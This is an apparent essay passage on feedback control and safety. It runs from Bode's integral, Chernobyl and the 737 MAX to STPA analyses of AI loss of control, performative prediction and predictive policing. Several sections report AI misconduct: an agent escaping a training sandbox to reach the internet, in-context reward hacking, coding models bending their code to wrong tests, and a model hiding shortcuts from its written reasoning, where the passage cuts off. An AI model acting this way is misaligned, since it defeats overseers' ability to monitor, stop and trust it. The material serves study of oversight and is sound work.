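If the gain *k* is 1/4 or less, both roots lie between 0 and 1, and the error dies away without oscillating. Above 1/4, the roots are a pair of complex numbers, and the error oscillates. The two roots have the same size and their product is *k*, so each has size √*k*, and the oscillations change by that factor at every step. They shrink only if *k* is below 1. When *k* is 1.2, they grow by about 9.5% a step, since √1.2 is about 1.095.

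One step of delay halves the highest safe gain, from 2 to 1. For readings *d* steps old, the limit is 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)), which is 0.62 for two steps, 0.28 for five and 0.15 for ten. A controller with delayed readings therefore has to make smaller corrections, so disturbances do more damage before it removes them.

Another remedy is to have the controller store its last correction and a rule for how that correction affects the room. It can then calculate the current error from the old reading, except for the effect of any new disturbance, so it could safely use the higher gain. But this gives the controller a memory and a simple model of the world, both of which count toward agency on some definitions.

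### Bode's integral

Even a well-designed feedback loop makes some errors worse. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, proved this in the 1940s. Gunter Stein, who designed aircraft controls at Honeywell, explains what it means in practice in *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), a lecture he first gave in 1989.

The result concerns how a loop handles disturbances of different speeds, from slow drifts to rapid shaking. For a disturbance that repeats at frequency *ω*, the sensitivity |*S*(*jω*)| is the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without. Feedback helps at frequencies where the sensitivity is below 1 and does harm where it is above 1. If the process and the controller are each stable by themselves, then

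∫₀^∞ ln |*S*(*jω*)| d*ω* = 0.

The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it does harm, so the two areas cancel exactly. If the process is unstable by itself, the total is positive:

∫₀^∞ ln |*S*(*jω*)| d*ω* = π × Σ Re(*p*).

The sum runs over the unstable poles *p*, which describe how fast the process diverges. For example, an error that grows as *e*³ᵗ has a pole at 3. The theorem applies to linear loops with one input and one output that the controller keeps stable. It also requires the loop's response to fall off quickly enough at high frequencies, as the response of physical equipment does. A controller that gets advance warning of a disturbance can do better than the theorem's limit.

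Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the control engineer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. Stein argues that a loop could spread the dirt too thinly to notice over an infinite range of frequencies only if it responded very precisely across that whole range. Real equipment responds predictably only up to some limit, the "available bandwidth", so nearly all the dirt has to stay at frequencies below that limit.

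Suppose a feedback loop cuts disturbances below 2 radians per second (about 0.3 cycles per second) to a tenth of their size. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is −2.3, so the total reduction over that range is 2 × 2.3 = 4.6. If the available bandwidth is 12 radians per second, an equal increase has to occur between 2 and 12. Spread evenly, it comes to 0.46 at each frequency, which makes errors there about 1.6 times as large. An unstable pole at 3 radians per second would add another 3π = 9.4 to the required increase, raising the factor to about 4.1.

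The same limit applies to balancing a broomstick on one hand. If nearly all of the stick's weight is at the top, its unstable pole *p* is √(*g*/*L*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *L* is the stick's length. Stein estimates that a person can respond well up to about 2 cycles per second, or roughly 12.5 radians per second. If the sensitivity is spread evenly over that range, it equals *e*^(π*p*/12.5), which is about 2 for a four-foot stick, 4 for a one-foot stick and 17 for a three-inch stick. When sensitivity is that high, even a small imperfection in the person's response can make the loop unstable, which is why nobody can balance a pencil on a fingertip for long.

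The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, had an unstable pole at 6 in some conditions, so flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. Because its fuselage bent and its computers sampled slowly, its controls did not work predictably above about 40 radians per second. From these two numbers and the performance the designers wanted, Stein calculates that any controller would have amplified some errors by a factor of at least 1.75. Military rules required a phase margin, which measures how much extra lag a loop can tolerate, of 45 degrees, and the best possible design had 35.

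Several teams had used automated design software, which hid this limit until late in the project. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the rules for it. It then completed 374 flights without incident, so a small margin does not always lead to an accident. Stein still recommends an available bandwidth at least ten times the unstable pole.

### Saturated actuators

Bode's theorem assumes that the actuator can deliver any correction the controller calls for. Real actuators have limits, and a controller can keep an unstable process steady only while the necessary correction is within those limits. Suppose an error grows by 20% at each step and the actuator can remove at most 1 unit per step. An error of 4 grows to 4.8, and the actuator brings it down to 3.8. An error of 6 grows to 7.2, and the actuator brings it down only to 6.2, so the error keeps growing even with the maximum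 correction at every step.

Limits on how fast control surfaces can move have a similar effect. In simulations of the X-29, small commands produced a large overshoot that settled down. Slightly larger commands made the control surfaces move at their maximum speed, and the simulated aircraft diverged. An early Saab Gripen fighter crashed on landing in February 1989 because of unstable oscillations with saturated actuators. Saab redesigned the control software, but another Gripen crashed for similar reasons in 1993.

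Stein also interprets the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as a control failure. At low power the reactor was unstable, because more steam in its tubes strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. Operating rules therefore prohibited sustained running below 700 megawatts of heat, compared with 3,200 in normal operation. During preparations for a test, an operator forgot to switch on the automatic power control, and the power fell to 30 megawatts. The operators raised it to 200 by withdrawing control rods until only six to eight remained, although the rules required at least 30. They also switched off automatic shutdown circuits twice.

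When the test began, steam built up and the controller inserted all the rods available to it at their maximum speed. This was too little and too slow to stop the power from rising to an estimated 300,000 megawatts, which destroyed the reactor. Stein calculates that the reactor ran away no faster than a ten-foot broomstick falls, and a person can easily balance one. The controls failed because the operators had left them so little capacity to correct the rise. An international inquiry in 1992 added that the rods' graphite ends could briefly strengthen the reaction as they entered, so the emergency correction may at first have increased the power.

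### One sensor on the 737 MAX

A loop can also fail when its actuator works perfectly but its sensor is wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which read the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down if the angle was too steep.

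The day before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, mechanics fitted a replacement angle-of-attack sensor. According to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, an earlier repair had left the sensor 21 degrees out of alignment, and nobody caught the error during installation. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, also covers the flight before the crash, whose crew met the same nose-down commands, cut power to the tail's electric motor and landed safely, but left important details out of their written report. The next crew took off with the same sensor, and all 189 people aboard died. In March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS again on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, killing another 157.

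The US aviation regulator (FAA, 2022) treats three features of MCAS as separate safety problems: it relied on a single sensor, it could repeat its command after the pilots had countered it, and it could move the tail too far. These problems made each other worse. Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019) explains that Boeing knew a faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly. But Boeing assumed that the pilots would return the tail to its proper position each time, so a second activation would be no more dangerous than the first. It also assumed that one activation would move the tail by at most 0.6 units, although the final version could move it by 2.5 at low speed.

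Suppose the pilots undo only 2 of those 2.5 units each time. After five activations, the tail is 2.5 units out of position, as far as a single uncountered activation would have moved it. Boeing's assumption about the pilots was a wrong process model, a mistaken picture of how the controlled process will respond.

The pilots had no process model of MCAS, since neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned it. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how Boeing rejected a cockpit light that would have shown when MCAS was operating. The people in the oversight loop therefore had working controls but didn't know what they were correcting.

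Boeing's revised software compares two sensors, so it can detect a disagreement but not determine which sensor is right. Stein gives the general rule that a system needs 2*f* + 1 channels to outvote *f* faulty ones. If each of three channels has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour, and failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about three in a million. But a software error copied into all three will defeat the vote, so the Airbus A320 uses two brands of processor and programs written by different teams. A shared design error can disable several alarms at once, just as an agent with access to them could.

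### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered most of the loss within minutes. In a joint report that September, the staffs of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, found that a mutual fund company had started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded during the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

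High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. At 2:45 p.m. the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

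A simple model shows how the program could have reinforced itself. Suppose it sells *s*(*t*) contracts in minute *t*, each of them changes hands *n* times, and unrelated trading adds *B* contracts a minute. Then

*s*(*t* + 1) = 0.09 × [*B* + *n s*(*t*)].

If *B* is 10,000 and each contract changes hands five times, the program settles at about 1,640 contracts a minute. The loop's gain is 0.09 × 5 = 0.45, so each burst of selling causes a smaller one. If each contract changes hands 12 times, the gain is 1.08, and sales grow by about 8% a minute until something else stops them. The gain reaches 1 when each contract changes hands about 11 times. These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out falling prices and buyers who withdraw, which would both make the real market less stable.

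The company had used trading volume to gauge how much selling the market could absorb. This works on an ordinary day, when high volume usually means many willing buyers. The regulators warned that it can fail in a stressed market, where volume may be high because traders are passing the same contracts back and forth.

The exchange's operator disputed how much the program had contributed to the crash, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with helping to cause it by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders. So at least one person was deceiving other traders that day, but the selling program would have responded in the same way to honest trading of the same volume.

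### Accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), covers all of these cases. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety limits, which can happen even if every part works as designed. The system includes the people who operate, manage and regulate the machine.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method for finding such failures in advance. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the control loops, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause each one. A control action can be unsafe in four ways.

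| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller fails to act when it needs to | A Chernobyl operator does not switch on the automatic power control |
| The controller acts when it shouldn't | MCAS pushes the nose down when the aircraft is not close to stalling |
| The controller acts at the wrong time | The controller with late readings keeps cooling a room that is already too cold |
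| The controller acts for too long or too short a time | The selling program keeps selling while buyers withdraw |

An analyst would ask the same four questions about an off switch for an AI system. Someone might fail to press it, press it during a task that is dangerous to interrupt, press it too late, or let the system restart too soon. For each case, the analyst would then ask about the sensors, the delays and what the overseer believes. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be especially difficult when people oversee AI, because people and AI systems work at different speeds.

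### STPA applied to AI

Barrett and colleagues focused on a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains an AI system. They listed how AI could cause failures in the controller, the process, the actuators and the sensors. For example, regulators may not set safety limits in time because AI develops faster than regulation. Overseers may be unable to process information as fast as the AI does, or a company may be reluctant to switch off a system it depends on heavily.

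Barrett and colleagues include agency in the same scheme. In one example, an AI system has goals that its designers didn't intend, and it obeys a kill switch only when obeying doesn't interfere with those goals. They classify the cause as a faulty process model, because the overseers assumed the system had the intended goals. This makes a resisting agent easy to compare with a misaligned sensor. But the classification doesn't give the overseers a way to find out what the goals are, and Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not try to solve alignment.

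They point out that STPA already deals with organisations in which a weaker intelligence controls a stronger one, as when a chief executive manages thousands of employees. But they warn that AI may differ from a company in its speed and in how widely it can deceive. They leave out groups of AI agents and systems that improve themselves. They also do not compare STPA with other methods, so their work shows that it can produce useful questions about AI, but not that it finds more hazards than the alternatives.

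*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* studies a more specific case, the coding agents that AI companies use in their own research. It defines loss of control as no longer being able to limit, audit, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. This definition includes the time limit that Wiener thought essential and doesn't require the agents to intend anything. The paper applies STPA and two related methods to an imagined AI company based on public documents.

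The analysis found that a correct control action could be useless if monitoring or intervention came too late, and that everyday variations in how people work could gradually make safeguards less accurate and less independent of one another. Published safety frameworks also gave too little detail about who was responsible for what for outsiders to check whether some feedback loops existed. The analysis studied an imagined company, so these are possible weaknesses rather than observed accidents.

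The essay *Engineering a Safer World* describes another way to lose feedback. If a company automates its research, fewer people see what is going on, so there are fewer potential whistleblowers. This would weaken oversight even if the AI systems doing the research behaved perfectly. The essay's author had used one of Leveson's generic control-structure diagrams as a starting point for modelling such risks at the UK government's AI safety institute in 2024.

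### Thirty-five seconds

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox through a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The company expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

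In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's precautions, which include sandboxes, monitoring, ways of blocking dangerous actions and a central system for stopping jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system connects every research job that runs a model and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The table compares the September incident with what would have happened if someone had ordered a stop as soon as staff acknowledged the alert and the halt had taken effect 35 seconds later. It assumes, for illustration, that the agent issues one command every two seconds.

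| Stage | September incident | With a 35-second halt | Commands issued during the stage with a 35-second halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question to alert | About 12 minutes | About 12 minutes | 360 |
| Alert to acknowledgement | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 90 |
| Acknowledgement to stop | About 147 minutes | 35 seconds | About 17 |
| Total | About 162 minutes | About 15.5 minutes | About 467 |

At the same rate, the agent would have issued about 4,860 commands during the September incident, so the faster halt would have prevented about 90% of them. Most of the remaining delay comes before anyone gives the order to halt. Halving the 35 seconds would prevent only about 9 more commands, while halving the time before the alert would prevent 180. The 35-second figure covers only the oversight loop's actuator, not the time its sensor takes to detect a problem or the time people take to decide.

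Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on how fast the process runs, as it does for a broomstick. If the agent worked ten times as fast, it would issue about 175 commands after the order to stop. Some actions also can't be undone. Stopping the agent prevents it from sending another question to an outside chatbot but doesn't recall the ones already sent.

OpenAI also designed Control Room so that model output stops if Control Room itself fails. This is a sensible default for research, where an interrupted job usually wastes only time and money. Stopping the output would be dangerous if the AI were controlling an unstable system, such as a Segway or the X-29, and overseers would need a backup controller ready to take over.

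Lawmakers have proposed compulsory kill switches for AI, but Stan reports that experts doubt they would be enough. Large models run across many data centres, which engineers have built without a single point of failure, and a company may not control all the data centres its model runs on. The redundancy that keeps a service running through a fault can also make it harder to shut down on purpose.

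An automatic halt would remove the three minutes of human reaction time, much as the futures exchange's safeguard paused trading without waiting for a person. It would also interrupt harmless jobs whenever the alert was wrong, which could tempt staff to turn it off, as the operators at Chernobyl did with safety systems. OpenAI had expected the September run to stop automatically. Two days before that incident, California's governor signed an order telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

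## When predictions and training feed back on themselves

The reactor at Chernobyl and the software on the 737 MAX failed within minutes. A learned model can drive a feedback loop out of control over months or years, because its owners keep retraining it on data that its own predictions helped produce. This can happen even if no part of the loop plans anything.

### Forecasts that move their target

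Most machine learning assumes that a prediction has no effect on the thing it predicts. This is true of weather forecasts but not of a bank's forecasts about its borrowers. If the bank's model rates someone as risky, the bank charges them a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when the owner of such a model follows the usual practice of retraining it on the latest data.

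Suppose a website forecasts attendance at a weekly street market, in thousands. Ten thousand people would come anyway, and others come because they expect a crowd, so a forecast of *θ* makes the average attendance 10 + *εθ*. Each week, the site replaces its forecast with the average attendance that the last forecast produced:

*θₜ₊₁* = 10 + *εθₜ*.

The table starts from a forecast of zero. Its last two rows use a negative *ε*, which would suit a traffic forecast because drivers avoid roads they expect to be busy.

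| Retraining round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ε* = 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 19.38 | 19.69 |
| *ε* = 1.1 | 0 | 10 | 21 | 33.1 | 46.41 | 61.05 | 77.16 |
| *ε* = −0.5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 6.88 | 6.56 |
| *ε* = −1.1 | 0 | 10 | −1 | 11.1 | −2.21 | 12.43 | −3.67 |

A forecast comes true only if *θ* = 10 + *εθ*, so *θ* = 10/(1 − *ε*). When *ε* is 0.5, this gives 20, and each round of retraining halves the forecast's distance from 20. When *ε* is 1.1, each extra thousand in the forecast brings 1,100 more people, so the forecast grows until there are no more visitors to attract. The formula then gives −100, which is meaningless for a crowd, and retraining moves the forecast away from it. Perdomo and colleagues work through the same case with 1 in place of 10.

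*ε* is the gain of the loop. The runaway forecast is positive feedback, like the squeal of a loudspeaker, and the growing swings in the last row resemble those of the controller with late readings. The swings are easy to stop, unlike the runaway growth. If the site moves its forecast halfway toward the latest result each time, the forecasts for *ε* = −1.1 go 0, 5, 4.75 and soon settle near 4.76. With *ε* = 1.1, smaller steps only slow the growth.

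Some forecasters want their predictions to prove false, as when a doctor predicts an illness in order to prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes this wish to influence the outcome from the need for accuracy. If the doctor succeeds, the resulting data misleads anyone who retrains a model on it. In a well-known case from 2015, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that relied on the model to cut back their care would have removed the treatment that produced the good results.

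### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues generalise the condition on *ε* to models with many parameters. They write *D*(*θ*) for the data that appear when the owner uses model *θ*, and call the loop *ε*-sensitive if

*W*(*D*(*θ*), *D*(*θ′*)) ≤ *ε* × ‖*θ* − *θ′*‖

for every pair of models. *W* is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that one would have to shift the data points to turn one set of data into the other. Two further numbers describe the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The slope of the loss changes by at most *β* times any change in the model or the data, and the loss curves upward everywhere by at least *γ*. Retraining then converges to a single stable model if

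*ε* < *γ*/*β*,

and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. For squared error, *β* equals *γ*, which gives the market's limit of 1.

Retraining can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. If the loss is linear rather than curved, retraining can jump between the two most extreme models forever, no matter how weakly the world responds. Some loops have no stable model. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least 1/2, and 1 whenever it is lower. Every forecast then produces data that contradict it, and retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0.

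Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that retrained a credit-scoring model while applicants adjusted details such as how many credit lines they had open. In a version with two adjustable features, retraining settled near the best model when applicants responded weakly and oscillated when they responded strongly. The applicants are the only agents in that simulation, because the credit model only refits a curve.

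*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) widens the guarantee to any learner with low regret, meaning one that does almost as well over time as the best single model would have done on the same data. It makes no assumption about how the world responds. In the contrary example, a learner that alternated between 0.49 and 0.51 would have low regret, although neither forecast is ever right. The same question arises with language models, because text they write ends up in their successors' training data. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey with the same main title as the original paper, reports a proof that retraining still converges if the share of such text is small enough.

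A stable model does not always have the lowest error. In a simplified version of another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's probability of landing heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. Retraining settles on a forecast of 72.2%, which is exactly right once published. But a forecast of 75% has a slightly lower expected squared error, 0.2000 against 0.2006. That forecast is 2.5 percentage points too high, but publishing it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

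We can use this to check whether it helps to call the retrained forecaster an agent. An agent that wanted low error and understood its influence would announce 75%. Retraining settles at 72.2%, as the equation predicts, so the intentional stance gives the wrong answer. Other criteria give less clear results. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to act toward an objective, represent how its actions affect outcomes, and adapt when those effects change. The market forecaster has no such representation, but it does adapt, since its forecast would fall from 20 to 12.5 if *ε* fell from 0.5 to 0.2. By Kenton and colleagues' test, that response makes the forecaster and its retraining together look like an agent.

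Scientist AI's scaffold, by contrast, searches for a self-consistent answer before releasing any, so it would not need repeated retraining to find one.

### Patrols and recorded crime

Police forces use prediction software to decide where to patrol, and officers record more crime where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in region A and black balls for those in region B. Each day, the force draws a ball, sends its one officer to the matching region and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of that colour.

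Suppose both regions have the same crime rate. The proportion of red balls eventually settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution, which depends on the balls in the urn at the start and not on the crime rate. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, from all patrols in A to all in B. If it starts with hundreds of balls, the split stays close to its starting value, so the system preserves whatever imbalance the old records contained.

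If the crime rates differ at all, the region with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues use rates of 10% and 11% as an example. If the two regions start with equal numbers of crime records, the second region supplies 11/21, or 52.4%, of the new ones. Once its share of all records reaches 52.4%, it supplies 54.8% of the new ones. Its share keeps growing because it always supplies a larger share of the new records than it has of the old ones.

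The theorem describes the urn's eventual composition but not how quickly the urn approaches it. In this example, the larger pile grows by about 1.1% whenever the smaller one grows by 1%. Ignoring chance, an evenly split urn would reach 90–10 only after the smaller pile had grown about 3.5 billion-fold. Runaway feedback is a practical problem when crime rates differ more, when the urn starts nearly empty and chance dominates, or when the system discards old records and so gives more weight to recent ones.

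Ensign and colleagues used data for their simulations from Oakland, California, where Kristian Lum and William Isaac had studied PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes like earthquakes followed by aftershocks. Lum and Isaac had combined police records with estimates of drug use from public health surveys. Ensign and colleagues compared the region that had the most recorded incidents with two others. Each day, they removed each ball with a probability of 1%, and they ran every simulation 1,000 times.

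| | Busiest region | Second busiest | Randomly chosen region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents at the start | 609 | 379 | 7 |
| Estimated drug incidents per day | 3.69 | 2.82 | 2.36 |
| Correct share of patrols for the busiest region, compared with this one | – | 56.7% | 61.0% |

Over 1,000 simulated days, the busiest region's share rose toward 100% in both comparisons. The police record was far less accurate for the random region than for the second busiest, since the random region had almost two-thirds of the busiest region's estimated drug use but a record only about a ninetieth as long.

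Calls from residents weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where the officer went. If calls and discoveries count equally and both reflect the true rates, the formula from Ensign and colleagues puts the busiest region's share at 59.9% instead of 56.7% in the first comparison. That error is small, but in their simulation of PredPol itself, the system still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many resident calls.

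They correct for this by discarding some of the officer's discoveries, with a larger share discarded where patrols are more frequent. Suppose two regions both have a 10% chance of a discovery per visit, and A gets 900 visits while B gets 100. The officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the force discards 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, it keeps 9 from each, which correctly shows equal crime. The method filters only the program's inputs, so a city could use it without seeing the vendor's code. In simulations with the filter, PredPol's allocations still fluctuated, but around the correct shares instead of drifting.

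The correction relies on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they recorded twice as many offences per visit in A for the same behaviour, the corrected system would settle on twice as many patrols there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work without this assumption. Their model also leaves out deterrence, which Perdomo and colleagues mention as an effect of crime prediction. Patrols that prevent crime would add negative feedback to the loop.

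*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) finds a similar pattern in simulations of Baltimore, where algorithms spread patrols less evenly after about a year than on the first day. Crime is uneven too, so an uneven spread isn't necessarily an error. The study measures accuracy as the proportion of crimes that police detect, and we can't tell from that whether each region gets its proper share of patrols.

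An urn has no world model or plan, and it always responds to a ball in the same way. Calling it an agent that wants to police one neighbourhood would add nothing to the arithmetic, and could mislead a city into looking for a biased intention in the software when the fault is in how officers collect the data.

### Learners that change their own data

The forecaster of the lopsided coin could lower its error by influencing the coin, but retraining didn't make it do so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked which training methods would make a learner use this kind of influence. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data that the learner itself causes. For example, a news site can predict its readers' clicks better by learning their tastes or by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. They call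 the incentive to drive readers away hidden if training never leads the learner to act on it, and revealed if it does.

In the first of two very small tests, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast is zero for each. But a forecast above 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict at the next step. A learner fails the test if it accepts a larger error now for a smaller one later.

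The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 1/2 and lowers the next move's reward by 1. Training counts only the immediate reward, so the learner should always defect, even though this earns −1/2 per move and always cooperating would earn 0. A learner that cooperates is responding to future rewards that its designers meant it to ignore.

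Ordinary training almost never produced the effect. It appeared when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and slightly varies how fast each one learns.

| Training set-up | Did learners act on the hidden incentive? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the immediate score | Almost never |
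| Population-based training | Often with large populations, and more with short intervals between rounds of copying |
| An outer loop that rewards total score over several steps | Yes, but not when it counted only one step |
| Q-learning on the immediate reward, with 10% random moves | In three of five runs, with cooperation on 80–90% of moves |
| Population-based training that rotates learners among environments | Rarely, though up to 20% of moves with 10 learners and copying at every step |

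Population-based training had the effect even when it copied learners after every step and judged them on that step alone, so the effect does not require selection to use a longer time horizon than the learners. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner inclined to cooperate has probably just cooperated, so it starts the step in the better state, scores higher and is more likely to be copied. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move from experience, can fail for a related reason. If a learner tends to repeat its moves, its experience consists mostly of defection after defection and cooperation after cooperation, which hides the immediate advantage of defecting.

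Context swapping, the remedy in the last row, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner improves its copy, the benefit then goes to the competing learner that is placed there next.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Seeing an article at the top of the page increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the site less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also sped up changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation. Because the simulation was designed so that recommendations would change readers, it shows that a training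 method can amplify such changes, but not how large they are on real sites.

In the first test, the learner is just two adjustable numbers with no input, so it can't represent the future or plan for it. Yet the population behaves as if it were investing. If the experimenters removed the link between a high forecast and easier data, selection would stop favouring high forecasts. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the selection process would therefore be the agent and the two numbers its product. Calling the selection process an agent is useful here because it leads us to expect, correctly, that the system will exploit a new way of making its data easier. This view also supports the rule in consequence-invariant training against choosing among saved models by their accuracy after release, since doing so is a slow form of population-based training. The Q-learning result suggests that avoiding such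 selection may not be enough.

### Language models with a score in the loop

A language model can adjust to a score without retraining when its input includes the scores of its earlier attempts. Alexander Pan and other researchers named this in-context reward hacking in 2024. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes how a model with fixed parameters can change its outputs over time through its context and feedback from its environment.

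Suppose a charity has a model rewrite its appeal before each mailing, and shows it the earlier versions with the percentage of readers who clicked on each. The list has 100,000 subscribers, and 2% of them, or 2,000 people, click on the first version. The model tries more alarming subject lines and raises the rate to 3%, but 2% of readers now unsubscribe after every mailing. After twenty of these mailings, the list has shrunk by a third to about 66,800 subscribers, and 3% of them is again about 2,000 people. The model's input doesn't show this loss because it includes only the click rate, which is still 3%.

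The feedback itself can also be wrong. *COBALT* (2026) tests coding models that revise their programs after seeing the results of test cases, some of which the researchers had made incorrect. The models can edit their own code but not the tests. For instance, if a test wrongly expects 2 + 3 to equal 6, a model could report the fault or add a special rule that returns 6 for those inputs. Even the latest models often changed their code to fit the wrong feedback. Training on examples with deliberate errors reduced this behaviour, but a considerable amount remained.

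*Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes other set-ups, in which one model writes an answer, then repeatedly grades it and revises it to raise the grade. The grades can rise while the answers get worse, because the model learns what its own grading overlooks. A second copy of the model would be a poor check because it would overlook the same things. Airbus uses different teams to write its redundant flight software to avoid this kind of shared error.

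Describing these systems as agents is more useful than it was for the urn. Someone who knows only that the charity's model is given click rates can predict that its emails will become more clickable, and that its approach would change if the charity also gave it unsubscription rates. Miehling and colleagues also place language models above thermostats on their scale because a model can adapt to its context, though they think it has mostly learned correlations between prompts and responses rather than the effects of actions. But a program that altered a few words at random and kept whichever version got more clicks would drift toward alarming emails too, after many more mailings. The score determines which way the emails drift, and what the model has learned about readers makes the drift faster.

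### Training as a control loop

Training fits the same diagram as a thermostat. The controlled process is the model, the sensor reading is the score its outputs receive, and the target is the best possible score. The training algorithm is the controller, and it acts by changing the model's weights.

Some of the faults are therefore familiar. Suppose a single weight has error *x* and loss *hx*²/2. Each step of gradient descent, the standard training method, subtracts the learning rate *η* times the slope *hx*, so the next error is (1 − *ηh*)*x*. This is the equation for the room controller with up-to-date readings, with *ηh* as the gain. Training converges if *ηh* is between 0 and 2, and the error grows without limit if *ηh* is greater than 2. Engineers notice quickly because the loss rises, and they lower the learning rate.

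A bad sensor is harder to notice because the score keeps improving. *Sailing by the Stars* relates this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits a set of small grid-world tests, concludes that the problem is structural because it arises when a capable model optimises a stand-in for the real aim. Standard improvements to how the model explores or assigns credit may not solve it. This resembles the thermostat near the oven, except that training searches for ways to affect the reading, so a heating system trained this way might learn to warm the thermometer.

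*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) improves a model's prompt instead of its weights, in the hope that any trick the model acquires will be written in the prompt, where people can read it. It uses several tasks built to separate the score from the real aim. In one, questions sometimes come with a hint, and the model earns a reward only for giving the hinted answer. Another simulates users who differ in how receptive they are to flattery. In a third, the model links two words through a chain of common phrases and lists every reason a link might be invalid, and a grader then decides which links are valid. The researchers expected the model to stop listing flaws in this task, since an honest list could lower its grade.

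In the third task, the sensor depends partly on the model's own honesty, so training can make the sensor less reliable. Google accidentally found an example of this.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use it as a sensor in the oversight loop, reading it to find out whether a model has solved a problem or cheated. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the written reasoning. Google did not use this run for any released model.

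Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. During training, talk of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If those features fairly reflect how often the model took shortcuts, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The table breaks them down.

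| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 88.8 | 80.1 |
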